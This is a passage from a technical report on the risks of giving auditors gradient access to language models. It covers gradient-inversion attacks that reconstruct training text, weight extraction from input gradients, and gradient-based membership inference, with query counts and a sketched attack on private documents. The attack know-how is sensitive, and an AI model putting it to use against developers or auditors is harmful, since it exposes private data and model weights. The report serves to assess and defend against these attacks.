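*TIGER* measures how far an embedding lies from the gradient's span and searches for embeddings that reduce this distance across the first 15 layers. This makes it much less sensitive to rounding than *DAGER*, which uses a pass-or-fail test. Storing Gemma 3 4B's gradients in bfloat16 lowered *TIGER*'s score for four 16-token sequences from 99.1 to 94.5, while *DAGER* recovered nothing.

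Li and Li designed their attack for large batches of long texts. They use the gradient to collect likely tokens, assemble these into candidate sentences, and compute a gradient for each candidate. They then look for the few candidates whose gradients add up to the one they received. With 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens each, they scored 76.4 on GPT-J-6B, compared with 31.6 for *DAGER*. (The paper labels some of these scores ROUGE-L in one place and ROUGE-2 in another.) They report recovering meaningful text even from batches of 128 reviews. On GPT-2, the attack took 11 to 22 minutes for a batch of 16 reviews on a consumer graphics card.

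Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, attacked systems that freeze the model and train only adapters. Unlike LoRA, these adapters are narrow layers inserted between the model's own layers. They divided the adapter gradients as in the previous section, then applied a token test like *DAGER*'s. They recovered batches of 128 sentences perfectly on Qwen2.5-7B, but on GPT2-Large the attack failed completely on two of the three datasets once the batch reached 64.

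Chen and colleagues show that the attack can't recover more distinct tokens than the narrow layer has neurons, which in their setup is 640 for GPT2-Large and 1,792 for Qwen. This limit looks like a better explanation of the failure on GPT-2 than the one they suggest, GPT-2's one-way attention, because Qwen's attention also runs one way. They also say that the attack wouldn't apply directly to other methods of lightweight fine-tuning.

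The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for these attacks. In every row, the server knows the weights and hasn't tampered with them.

| Attack | Model | Batch | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | BERT-base, dropout on | 1 sentence of 5–9 words | 87.7 |
| Feng and colleagues | BERT-base, dropout on | 32 such sentences | 54.9 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 1 sequence of 16 tokens | 98.8 |
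| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 8 such sequences | 92.2 |
| Li and Li | GPT-J-6B | 8 reviews of up to 512 tokens | 88.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B with adapters | 128 short sentences | 100 |

### Attacks that need a tampered model

Some attacks work only if the server alters the model first. Diana and colleagues target tables of records, where wrong reconstructions are harder to spot than in text because a wrong income can look as plausible as the right one. Their server gives many neurons in the first layer the same weights but different biases, so that each neuron responds only to records above its own threshold. By comparing neighbouring neurons, the server can isolate the records that fall between two thresholds. An algebraic check then shows whether exactly one record falls there. If so, the server can compute that record exactly, along with its target value. If there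 are several, it tries new thresholds in the next round.

*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Guler, 2026) describes an attack on LoRA fine-tuning. The server sends participants a poisoned pretrained model and poisoned fine-tuning parameters, which make their data recoverable from their gradients. Unlike some earlier attacks, this one still works when the batch has more tokens than the adapter's rank. An ordinary auditor can't carry out this attack, because the developer chooses the weights.

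### Why an auditor's own prompts are different

All of these attacks recover the examples that went into the gradient. In the formula above, the attacker knows w and g and solves for x. An auditor who sends a prompt and receives its gradient already knows x, so even a perfect attack would only recover their own prompt. They also couldn't run the attack in the usual way, because they can't compute the gradient for a guessed x without the weights.

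The developer's training data affects the auditor's gradient only through the finished weights. For example, suppose two developers each train a model with a single weight and no bias. The first uses two examples, both with the input 1, whose targets are 2 and 4, so the best-fitting weight is 3. The second uses two examples with the input 1 and the target 3, and also arrives at a weight of 3. If an auditor sends both models the input 2 with the target 5, both output 6, the error is 1, and the gradient is 2. Because the weights are identical, the gradients would also match for any other input and target, so the auditor could not determine which training set produced which model.

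Whatever the model's size, gradients on the auditor's own prompts can't reveal more about the training data than the weights do. Training data can still leak, because large models memorise some of their training text, and a gradient may help to show whether a particular passage was in it. But the evidence for such leaks has to come from experiments on finished models. A high ROUGE score in federated learning isn't evidence of them, because there the gradient was computed on the same text that the attack recovers.

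The risk of revealing the model's weights gives a developer a better reason to hesitate before returning gradients on an auditor's prompts than gradient inversion does, since inversion would recover prompts the auditor already has.

### Where the attacks do carry over

The argument above fails when the gradient depends on the developer's text. In the clearest case, an auditor trying to trace a bad behaviour to its source asks for gradients on private documents, such as particular training examples or flagged user conversations. If the model's weights are public, this auditor is in the same position as the server in federated learning.

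Withholding the weights makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. A full parameter gradient includes the embedding table, and Feng and colleagues point out that the non-zero rows of that table's gradient show which tokens were in the batch. Reading them takes only the tokenizer. (If the model also uses the table as its output layer, every row may be non-zero, but the tokens that actually came next will tend to stand out.)

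An auditor without the weights could also get the developer's service to do the missing computation. They guess how a private document begins, submit the guess as their own prompt, and receive its gradient. From that gradient they can find the span of the guess's activations and check whether it lies inside the span of the private gradient. If it does, they add another token and try again. For a document of 100 tokens whose vocabulary they have already read off the embedding table, this would take at most 10,000 queries. None of the papers above tries this, and rounding might make the check fail. Still, a developer should be more cautious about giving the same auditor gradients on both private documents and the auditor's own prompts than about giving either alone.

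Private text can also enter the gradient unintentionally. If the interface places a confidential system prompt before the auditor's text, the prompt's tokens contribute to the gradient because the model's predictions for later tokens depend on them. Documents that the system retrieves and adds contribute in the same way. A developer who pads small requests with its own examples to reach a minimum batch size also adds private data to a gradient that would otherwise contain none.

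#### Checkpoints, optimiser state and stored gradients

An auditor investigating how a behaviour developed might ask for successive versions of the weights. After one step of plain gradient descent, the change in the weights is the batch's gradient times the learning rate, with the sign reversed, so anyone who has both versions and knows the learning rate can compute the gradient.

The optimiser's state can reveal just as much. Most language-model training uses some form of Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of recent gradients. With common settings, each new average is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the latest gradient. Someone with two consecutive averages can therefore recover the latest gradient exactly by subtracting nine tenths of the earlier average from the later one and multiplying the result by ten.

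How much this exposes depends on the batch size. One pretraining step for a large model may cover 4 million tokens, nearly a thousand times the width of a 4,096-wide layer, so the token test would exclude nothing. The largest batch in the papers above, 128 film reviews, has at most 65,536 tokens. Fine-tuning batches can be far smaller than that, and they may contain the safety training examples or user feedback that a developer most wants to protect. Li and Li's results suggest that sharing only the first and last weights of a short fine-tuning run wouldn't protect its data. None of this applies to an auditor who only queries checkpoints through an API, because they never see the weight changes.

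Some developers may keep a separate gradient for each training example to trace outputs back to their sources. Each is computed on a batch of one, which makes it the easiest kind of gradient to invert. In Li and Li's tests on GPT-J-6B, even *DAGER* scored 99.2 on ROUGE-1 for single film reviews. A developer should protect stored full-size gradients as carefully as the training text.

An auditor who can upload an adapter and receive its gradient on the developer's data has some of the malicious server's powers, because they control part of the model. The attack by Sami and colleagues wouldn't work unchanged, since it also requires a poisoned pretrained model. A cautious developer might not rely on that, and the simple precaution is to refuse uploaded adapters in any run that uses private data.

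### When the auditor's prompts are the secret

Auditors also have data to protect, namely their test prompts, which the enclave in AVERI's test of a Gemini model hid from Google.

Returning gradients could undo that protection. The developer knows the weights, as the server does in federated learning. If the prompts stay inside the enclave but the gradients pass through the developer's own systems, where it logs them or screens them for leaks, the developer could run the published attacks on the gradients with little or no change.

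The conditions would also suit the attacker because each gradient may come from a single prompt, the prompt is often much shorter than the model is wide, and dropout is off. Kalikman and colleagues scored 91.2 on single 128-token texts, even with a little noise in the gradient. The developer could confirm a reconstruction by comparing its gradient with the logged one. If the auditor had asked for the gradient of a particular forbidden answer, the developer could also recover that answer, which may be more sensitive than the prompt.

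Reconstructing an auditor's prompts from gradients matters when the developer has promised not to see or keep those prompts. It isn't a concern when the auditor uses an ordinary API, because the developer already has the prompts. Deleting the prompts but keeping their gradients would not honour the promise. The same applies to confidential fine-tuning data if the developer keeps the gradients or weight changes from the run. The access agreement should therefore give gradients the same confidentiality and deletion date as the text they were computed from.

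### Sorting requests by whose data is inside

| Request | Whose data is in the gradient | What inversion could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients on the auditor's own prompts | The auditor's | Nothing new for the auditor; the prompts, for a developer who wasn't supposed to see them |
| The same, with a hidden system prompt or padding | Both parties' | The text the developer added |
| Gradients on training documents or user conversations | The developer's or its users' | Those texts, most easily when each has its own gradient |
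| Successive weights or optimiser state | The developer's | Data from small fine-tuning batches; pretraining batches are far larger than any in these papers |
| Stored per-example gradients | The developer's | Individual training examples |
| Fine-tuning on the auditor's confidential data | The auditor's | That data, for a developer who keeps the gradients or weight changes |

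## Counting the input-gradient queries that would recover a model

An input gradient is far shorter than a parameter gradient and is usually all an auditor needs to search for prompts that break a model's safeguards. Releasing input gradients instead of parameter gradients can still expose the model's weights, because an input gradient depends on the weights of every layer. For the simplest models, a single query reveals all the weights. For a large language model, nobody has published a method that would recover the weights from any number of input gradients.

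### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are 2, −1 and 4, raising the first input by some amount raises the output by twice that amount, whatever the other inputs are. The gradient of the output is therefore the list of weights, (2, −1, 4), at every input.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) starts from this case. An auditor who sees only outputs gets one number per query, so they need three queries for this model and 784 for a linear model of the 28-by-28-pixel digits in the MNIST dataset. An auditor who sees gradients needs one query for either model. Passing the output through a sigmoid, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, barely helps the developer, because the sigmoid multiplies the gradient by a factor that the auditor can compute from the output.

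### Two layers

Milli and colleagues then prove a result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a single output. Each neuron applies the ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs and contributes the result to the output with a weight of its own. For example:

f(x) = 2 × max(x₁, 0) − 5 × max(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, 0)

The gradient is (2, 0) when only the first neuron is active, (−3, −4) when only the second is, (−1, −4) when both are, and (0, 0) when neither is. It is constant within each of these regions of input space, which Milli and colleagues call cells. When the input crosses from one cell to the next, the gradient changes by plus or minus one neuron's weights multiplied by its output weight.

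So the auditor has to find the jumps, and a binary search along a line will do it. Suppose they hold x₂ at 1 and vary x₁ from −4 to 3:

1. The gradient is (0, 0) at −4 and (−1, −4) at 3, so there is at least one boundary in between.
2. At the midpoint, −0.5, it is (−3, −4). This differs from (0, 0), so there is a boundary between −4 and −0.5.
3. At −2.25 it is (0, 0), so the boundary lies between −2.25 and −0.5. The auditor keeps halving the gap until it is too narrow to be likely to hold a second boundary.
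4. Subtracting the gradients on either side gives (−3, −4), which is the second neuron's weights times −5.
5. The auditor searches again to the right of this boundary. Near zero the gradient changes from (−3, −4) to (−1, −4), and the difference, (2, 0), belongs to the first neuron.

A jump doesn't show whether the neuron switched on or off. In this example, the first gradient is (0, 0), so both neurons were off at the start and each jump is a neuron switching on. In general, Milli and colleagues collect two more outputs per neuron and solve a set of linear equations, which gives a network that computes exactly the same function.

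The number of queries grows in proportion to h log h, where h is the number of neurons, and doesn't depend on the number of inputs, d. No method could do much better, because the network has dh + h weights and each query returns only about d numbers. With outputs alone, the auditor would need on the order of dh queries. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 1,000 neurons and 10,000 inputs would take about 10,000 gradient queries or 10 million output queries.

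The proof assumes that each neuron's input weights have length one and that no two neurons' weights point in the same direction. These assumptions don't restrict the result, since rescaling and merging neurons can satisfy both. The proof also assumes that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others', which does restrict the result because it rules out any network with more neurons than inputs. In addition, the network must have no biases, and the auditor must be able to submit any input, including two that are almost identical.

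### Copying image classifiers

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained an approximate copy instead of trying to recover the model exactly. They trained the copy to match both the target's outputs and its gradients, and compared it with a copy trained on outputs alone. When the target was a small MNIST network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, the copy trained with gradients reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries, while the copy trained on outputs alone needed 1,000. Even when the queries were random noise, 10 gradient queries gave 84% accuracy, compared with 71% for 10,000 output queries.

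MEGEX, an attack that Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara introduced in 2021, is designed for attackers who have no images to send to the target model. It trains a copy of the target together with a generator, a network that makes images on which the copy and the target disagree. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how changes to an image would affect the disagreement, which depends on the target's input gradient. Earlier methods estimated this gradient from extra output queries. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, MEGEX reached 81.13% accuracy with 2.5 million queries. The method without gradients needed 20 million queries to reach that accuracy, according to Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) in *SoK*, a comparison of 25 attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 91.61%.

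The table shows how much gradients saved in each case.

| Attack | Target network | Task | How many times fewer queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | One layer | MNIST | About 1,000 |
| Milli and colleagues | Small convolutional network | MNIST | 100 |
| Milli and colleagues | The same design | CIFAR-10 | At least 100 |
| Milli and colleagues | VGG-11 and ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10 |
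| MEGEX | ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 8 |

The advantage from gradients shrinks as the networks get more complex, and all of these networks are tiny by current standards. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and ResNet-34 about 21 million, so a 7-billion-weight language model is over 300 times larger than either. If the trend continued, gradients would speed up copying a language model by less than a factor of ten, but five rows of results from image classifiers are a poor basis for that forecast.

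These copies also don't contain the developer's weights. The MEGEX copy was a ResNet-18, while its target was a ResNet-34, which has more layers. This may not matter to an attacker who only wants a cheap substitute.

#### Smoothed gradients

Services that explain a model's decisions often return a processed gradient because the raw one is too noisy to read. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients at several randomly perturbed copies of the input. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients for copying a model. In *MEGEX*, Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022) found a large difference on CIFAR-10. Their copy ended at about 60% accuracy when the service averaged 25 gradients, and at about 40% when it averaged ten or one. More averaging helped the attacker, presumably because it cancelled some of the random perturbation.

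They also attacked Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. The attacker requests explanations for an image and a very slightly brighter version of it, then works out the gradient from the difference between the explanations. This requires the network to be linear between the two images. Miura and colleagues had found that the method worked on networks of four layers but not on ones as deep as ResNet-18, and they suggest that the linear regions of deep networks are too small for it.

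On Fashion-MNIST, an easier dataset, Integrated Gradients stopped the attack but SmoothGrad didn't. The two sets of SmoothGrad results probably differ because the attackers used the gradients differently. Milli and colleagues used them as extra training targets for the copy, and these can be approximate. MEGEX uses them to guide the generator, and on a hard task small errors misdirect it. A developer therefore can't assume that smoothing protects a model.

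#### Hidden weights with an open gradient interface

Oksuz and colleagues use both attacks to criticise the terms "black-box" and "white-box". Milli's attacker never sees the weights, which sounds like black-box access, but can query a service that returns the gradient at any chosen input. Oksuz and colleagues call this service a gradient oracle and consider it close to white-box access in what it can reveal. They recommend describing separately what the attacker knows about the model and what the service returns. In an audit, the statement "the weights never leave our servers" therefore covers only what the attacker knows about the model.

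They also caution that MEGEX needs many queries, so it doesn't show that every service returning gradients can be exploited with few. Their review covers 13 extraction attacks on classifiers for images, tables and graphs, none of which are language models.

### The fewest queries that could suffice

As with gradient norms, counting gives a lower limit on the number of queries for any model. To copy the weights exactly, an auditor needs at least one number per weight, if weights and gradients have the same precision and the weights can't be compressed. At a width of 4,096, an input gradient on a 1,000-token prompt contains about 4.1 million numbers. Copying a 7-billion-weight model would therefore take at least 1,700 such gradients, and copying a trillion-weight model of the same width would take at least 244,000.

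The limit falls as prompts get longer. With 100,000-token prompts, it is about 17 queries for the smaller model, so capping the number of queries does little unless prompt length is also capped.

An honest audit could easily exceed these limits. An auditor who searches for prompts that produce 100 different forbidden answers, with 500 steps per search and one gradient per step, would need 50,000 gradients. A developer can't allow this work and also keep the auditor below 1,700 queries, so any protection has to come from the difficulty of solving for the weights. That difficulty is considerable. The same count for ResNet-34 gives about 7,000 gradients of one class score each, and MEGEX used over 350 times that many queries without recovering any weights.

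### What token gradients reveal about the embedding matrix

A language model's input is a series of tokens, so an auditor can ask for two input gradients. The gradient with respect to the embeddings has 4,096 numbers per position if the model's width is 4,096. The gradient with respect to the choice of token has one number per position for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000. Each of these numbers estimates how the loss would change if that token had a little more weight at that position. Prompt searches need the token gradient, which an auditor without the weights can't compute from the embedding gradient because the conversion uses the model's embedding matrix.

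That conversion exposes part of the embedding matrix E, which has one row per token. If g is the embedding gradient at some position, the token gradient is Eg, and each of its entries is the dot product of a token's embedding with g. For example, a vocabulary of four tokens could have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

- If g is (3, 1), the token gradient is (3, 1, 4, 5).
- If g is (1, 2), it is (1, 2, 3, 0).
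- If g is (0, 1), it is (0, 1, 1, −1).

The third list is −0.2 times the first plus 0.6 times the second, so it adds no information. However many lists the auditor collects, only two will be independent, so the auditor concludes that the model's width is 2. The auditor also learns how the tokens relate to one another, since the third entry in every list is the sum of the first two, because the third embedding is the sum of the first two.

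The auditor can recover the span of E's columns from the lists, but not E itself, because a different matrix with the same span could have produced the same lists from different values of g. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, E has about 410 million entries, and the lists fix all but 16.8 million of its degrees of freedom. The auditor needs slightly more than 4,096 lists to determine the width, and could get them from a single prompt of about 4,100 tokens if the service returned the list for every position.

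An auditor who receives both kinds of gradient for the same prompts can recover E completely, because they know both g and Eg. In the example, the third token's embedding (a, b) satisfies 3a + b = 4 and a + 2b = 3, so it is (1, 1). A developer should therefore avoid returning both. A ranked list of the few hundred most promising replacement tokens at each position would work about as well for a prompt search as the full token gradient, and it would reveal only an ordering.

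This is derived from the algebra, and nobody appears to have tested it on a real model. Rounding would make it harder to tell when new lists stop being independent. This information can also be obtained without gradients. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, note that in 2024 Carlini and colleagues used only output probabilities to recover a language model's final projection matrix, with the same kind of ambiguity.

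### Deeper networks and transformers

Milli and colleagues left open whether their theorem extends to networks with one more layer. A deeper ReLU network still has cells with constant gradients, and the gradient still jumps between them, but Biswas and colleagues show why the jumps are harder to use. At a boundary belonging to a neuron in the second hidden layer, the jump's direction is that neuron's weights multiplied by the weights of the active first-layer neurons, so the attacker has to recover the first layer before separating the two.

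Recent attacks can recover several layers, but only in very small networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) attacks networks with four and six hidden layers, each 16 neurons wide, using only the predicted class. It recovers every neuron except those that are never or almost never active, and the copies agree with the originals on over 98% of random inputs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) notes that efficient attacks of this kind usually need 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks, typically ones whose layers don't get wider. It rules these attacks out for its own targets, which are larger image networks with widening layers and 16-bit arithmetic.

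Transformers also have widening layers. They alternate attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, each feed-forward block has 1,024 inputs and 3,072 neurons. Having more neurons than inputs violates the theorem's assumption that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

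#### Feed-forward blocks

Most transformers use smooth activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU, so the gradient changes gradually as the input moves, and a binary search has no cells or jumps to find. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) uses this gradual change instead. The Hessian is the table of how each entry of the gradient changes with each input. For a feed-forward block, it is a weighted sum of simple matrices, one for each neuron's weight direction. The Hessians of different outputs mix the same matrices in different proportions, so an attacker with enough Hessians can separate the directions.

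Hasan and Vassilev tried this on small image transformers whose blocks have 64 inputs. They estimated 16 Hessians from 8,193 output queries and recovered the weight directions with an average alignment above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. They then fitted the remaining weights and put the copied block back into the model, which agreed with the original on more than 92% of images. Rounding the outputs or adding noise to them seemed to protect the block until the researchers took larger steps between queries.

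They used no gradients. With gradients, 65 queries would be enough to estimate the Hessian of one output, or 1,040 for all 16. The saving is only eightfold because each output query returned a whole vector. The theorem for two-layer networks gives a much larger saving, but it compares gradient queries with queries that return a single number.

Shi and Fu attacked larger blocks, from Qwen3-0.6B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. These blocks are gated, meaning each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, and earlier attacks couldn't handle them. With 64-bit arithmetic, the copy of the Gemma block, which has about 24 million weights, had a typical error of 0.5%, and about 60% of the larger weights matched the stored values exactly. In four tests with lower-precision arithmetic, typical errors ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and no copy reproduced every stored weight. The attack also needs many queries, about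 28 million for a single block in some of the Qwen runs.

In both studies the attacker chose the inputs to one block and read its outputs. Shi and Fu say nobody has worked out how to get that information from a complete model's outputs. But an auditor with white-box access might not need to, because viewing and changing activations is very close to what these attacks require. The best demonstrations of weight recovery inside a modern transformer therefore show a risk of letting someone edit activations, which a developer who examines only gradients would miss.

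#### Attention layers

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives proofs rather than experiments for a single attention head that outputs one number. The head's parameters are a vector v, which determines what each token contributes, and a matrix W, which determines how much attention each token receives. A one-token input gets all the attention, so its output depends only on v. Once v is known, a two-token input gives one equation about W. To recover both, the attacker needs a number of output queries proportional to the square of the width.

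Input gradients would cut this to roughly the width itself. A one-token gradient is v. For tokens x₁ and x₂, where the last token sets the attention and the first receives a share a of it, the gradient with respect to x₁ is

av + a(1 − a)(v·(x₁ − x₂))Wx₂

The auditor knows v and can compute a from the output, so a single query gives them Wx₂. If x₂ has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, Wx₂ is a column of W. At a width of 4,096, the auditor would need 4,097 gradient queries, compared with about 16.8 million queries using outputs alone. This calculation is also a derivation, and it covers one head in one layer.

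Real attention layers have many heads. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that an attacker can't in general recover the parameters of several heads, because different parameters can produce identical outputs. Later work instead looks for a standard form that all equivalent parameter settings share. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) recovers such a form from outputs and extends the method to a one-layer transformer. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) shows that two multi-head layers that give the same outputs on every three-token input also do so on longer ones, so an attacker doesn't need long prompts to tell layers apart. None of this extends to recovering a stack of dozens of layers from its final output.

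#### Inputs that aren't tokens

All of these methods except the embedding derivation need inputs that an ordinary language-model interface doesn't accept. The binary search, for example, moves along a line in ever smaller steps, which requires inputs between tokens that don't exist. Some interfaces accept embeddings directly so that researchers can tune a prompt as a list of numbers. An auditor using one could supply the inputs these methods need, at least for the first layer. A developer who returns input gradients therefore has good reason to accept only tokens, unless the audit needs embeddings.

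### The largest models recovered so far

The largest complete network whose weights anyone has recovered appears to be a ReLU network with 1.2 million parameters. Shi and Fu credit this result to Canales-Martínez and colleagues, who used the network's outputs but no gradients. A trillion-parameter model is about 800,000 times larger. The Gemma block is bigger than that ReLU network, but it is only part of a model, and the attacker had direct access to it. The largest target of an input-gradient attack is the ResNet-34 that MEGEX imitated. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) judged complete recovery "impractical for billion-parameter models", and none of the newer results overturns that.

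Charnock and colleagues also warn that activations and gradients help evaluators to reverse engineer a model, "potentially enabling them to recover internal parameters", and cite Milli and colleagues. Unlike the paper they cite for weights, this one uses gradients, and it supports the general point that gradients can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to extract a model. But Milli and colleagues recovered parameters only for networks with at most one hidden layer. For larger image classifiers, they trained a separate network to copy the target's behaviour. The paper doesn't show that an evaluator could recover a frontier model's parameters.

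The warning may still hold for parameter gradients, which reveal activations and errors throughout the model. For input gradients on ordinary token prompts, the demonstrated risks are that an attacker could imitate a small classifier with fewer queries and, in theory, recover most of the embedding matrix. A developer can reasonably grant access to input gradients for a bounded audit, although no theorem rules out a better attack.

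## Judging whether gradients show that a text was in the training data

An auditor who has a text may want to know whether a developer trained on it. For example, a newspaper might suspect that a developer used its archive, or an evaluator might suspect that a benchmark's questions leaked into the training data. Membership inference tries to answer this question using the trained model. The auditor supplies the text and gets evidence about whether it was in the training data, so the method doesn't reconstruct any text. Both gradients and the loss can provide this evidence, and researchers disagree about how much gradients add beyond the loss.

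### Why training leaves a trace in the gradient

When a model closely fits a training example, the gradient on that example is small because little error remains to correct. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) based an attack on this. They found that in a network trained on shopping records, gradients on the training examples shrank during training, but gradients on other examples did not.

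The pattern fails in the earlier one-weight model, trained on the input 1 with the targets 2 and 4. The weight settles at 3, where the errors, and therefore the gradients, are 1 and −1. Training stops there because the gradients cancel. An example the model never saw, with the input 1 and the target 3, has a gradient of zero, so an auditor who treated the smallest gradient as a sign of membership would wrongly pick that example.

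Training texts tend to have low loss and small gradients, and this pattern is more reliable in a network with millions of weights because it can fit its examples individually. But a new weather report made of stock phrases will also have a low loss and a small gradient, so every test in this section has to distinguish text the model has seen from text that is merely easy to predict.

### Scoring a membership test

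A membership test gives each text a score, and the auditor calls the text a member if the score passes a threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is a stricter measure. It is the share of members that pass when the threshold lets through only, say, 0.1% of non-members.

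Two tests with the same AUC can differ greatly in how many members they find at a low false-positive rate. Suppose test A gives 10% of members higher scores than any non-member, but can't tell the other members from non-members. Test B gives 10% of non-members lower scores than any member, but can't tell the other non-members from members. Both have an AUC of 0.55. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, test A finds about 10% of members and test B finds 0.11%. Test A could occasionally support a claim that a particular document was in the training data, whereas test B can only show that some documents were not.

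A simple threshold on the loss behaves like test B. A high loss suggests that the text was not in the training data, but a low loss is ambiguous. In one experiment in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), about a third of non-members had a loss of exactly zero, so no threshold could bring the false-positive rate below 33%. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) reports that a loss test identified 0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It argues that the false-positive rates of 3% to 40% used in earlier papers are too high to mean much in practice. Some newer papers, such as *LeakBoost* (2026), therefore treat the AUC as supplementary. Of the three language-model papers discussed below, two still use a false-positive rate of 5%, and the third relies mainly on the AUC.

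### Whether gradients add anything to the loss

Nasr and colleagues trained a second network to recognise members of the target model's training set from the model's gradients, activations, outputs and loss. It learned from 25,000 known members, half of that set. On DenseNet, an image classifier, the attack was right 74.3% of the time, compared with 54.5% using outputs alone and 50% for guessing. On AlexNet, an older classifier, accuracy was 75.1% with last-layer gradients and 74.6% with outputs alone, and activations from the layers before the output added nothing. The gain from gradients therefore ranged from about 20 points to half a point, and it depended on knowing much of the training set, which few auditors would.

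Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that an ideal attacker needs only the loss. Their proof assumes that the probability of training ending at particular weights θ depends only on the total training loss at those weights:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−total training loss / T)

T measures how random the training is. Now compare the probability of reaching θ with a text z in the training set and without it. The other examples contribute the same factors to both, so those factors cancel. What remains, after taking logarithms, is the score

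(τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T

Here ℓ(θ, z) is the model's loss on the text, and τ(z) is roughly the loss that models trained without the text would have on it. The weights appear only in ℓ(θ, z), so no other information from them would help in judging whether the text was in the training data.

For example, suppose T is 1. If a text has a loss of 2 and models trained without it typically have a loss of 3 on it, its score is 1, which raises the probability that it was in the training data from 50% to about 73%. If another text has a loss of 1 and a typical loss of 1, its score is 0 and the probability stays at 50%, even though its loss is lower. The theorem is therefore about a calibrated loss. An auditor can seldom calibrate exactly, because that requires comparable models trained without the text.

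This explains why the same paper's gradient-based score beat a simple loss threshold on a small model that distinguished trucks from boats, by 57.0% to 54.4% in the smallest experiment and by 51.8% to 51.0% in the largest. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the simple threshold isn't calibrated for each example. The gradient score also compares the weights of two models entry by entry, which doesn't work for neural networks, since two networks can compute the same function with quite different weights.

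Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) challenged the assumption behind the theorem in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* The assumption would hold if training added carefully chosen noise and shrank its steps towards zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes larger steps, and its randomness comes from which examples fall into each batch. The probability of reaching particular weights then also depends on the gradient and the Hessian, the table of how each entry of the parameter gradient changes with each weight.

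Their theorem has its own assumptions:

- The loss is bowl-shaped near the final weights, and training has settled around the bottom of the bowl. A language model that makes roughly one pass over its data has probably not settled in this way, and developers usually train with Adam instead of plain gradient descent.
- Removing one record changes neither the bowl's shape nor its depth. Suri and colleagues expect this to fail for outliers, which are often the records most worth asking about.

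They used the theorem to build an attack that combines the loss with an estimate of how far, and in which direction, the record moved the final weights. They tested it on a network with about 22,500 weights that sorts shopping records into 100 categories. They compared the attack with LiRA, which trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and doesn't use the target model's weights.

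| Attack | AUC | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.531 | 0.00% |
| LiRA | 0.644 | 0.98% |
| Suri and colleagues' attack | 0.703 | 7.52% |

A self-influence score, which also uses the Hessian, did no better than the loss. The new attack narrowly outperformed LiRA on one image dataset and did worse than LiRA on another.

The attack requires knowing every other record in the training set, and it gets much worse without them. Suri and colleagues checked whether that knowledge explained the whole advantage. On a smaller version of the data, their attack had an AUC of 0.791, while a loss-based attack with the same knowledge had 0.737, so some of the advantage came from the weights. But the Hessian of a 7-billion-weight model would have about 49 quintillion entries, and even an approximation that avoids storing it took 85 seconds per record on the tiny network.

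Gradients therefore contain some membership information that the loss doesn't, at least in small models. The best demonstration requires an attacker who has almost the whole training set, which fits a developer checking its own model better than it fits an outsider. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still cites the older theorem as one reason to study only black-box attacks.

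### Two gradient tests for language models

Two papers from 2026 report much larger gains on language models. The gradient deviation score (GDS), from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, works as follows:

1. Attach an untrained LoRA adapter to each matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers.
2. Run the text through the model once, forwards and backwards, without changing any weights.
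3. For each adapter, compute eight statistics of the gradient. They describe its size, where its largest entries sit in the matrix, and how concentrated it is in those entries.
4. Give the statistics to a small classifier trained on texts already labelled as members or non-members.

Gradients tended to be smaller and more concentrated on texts that were in the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested five models with 2.7 to 7 billion weights. They trained the classifier on 30% of each dataset and tested it on the rest.

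*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-induced feature drift, or G-Drift. The method takes one step up the gradient, which makes the model slightly worse at the text, and measures what changes. The classifier receives seven numbers: the loss, the score of the correct token, and the projection of the model's last hidden activations onto a random direction, each measured before and after the step, plus the distance the activations moved. Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-Neo 2.7B and Gemma 3 4B on the members before using these models as targets.

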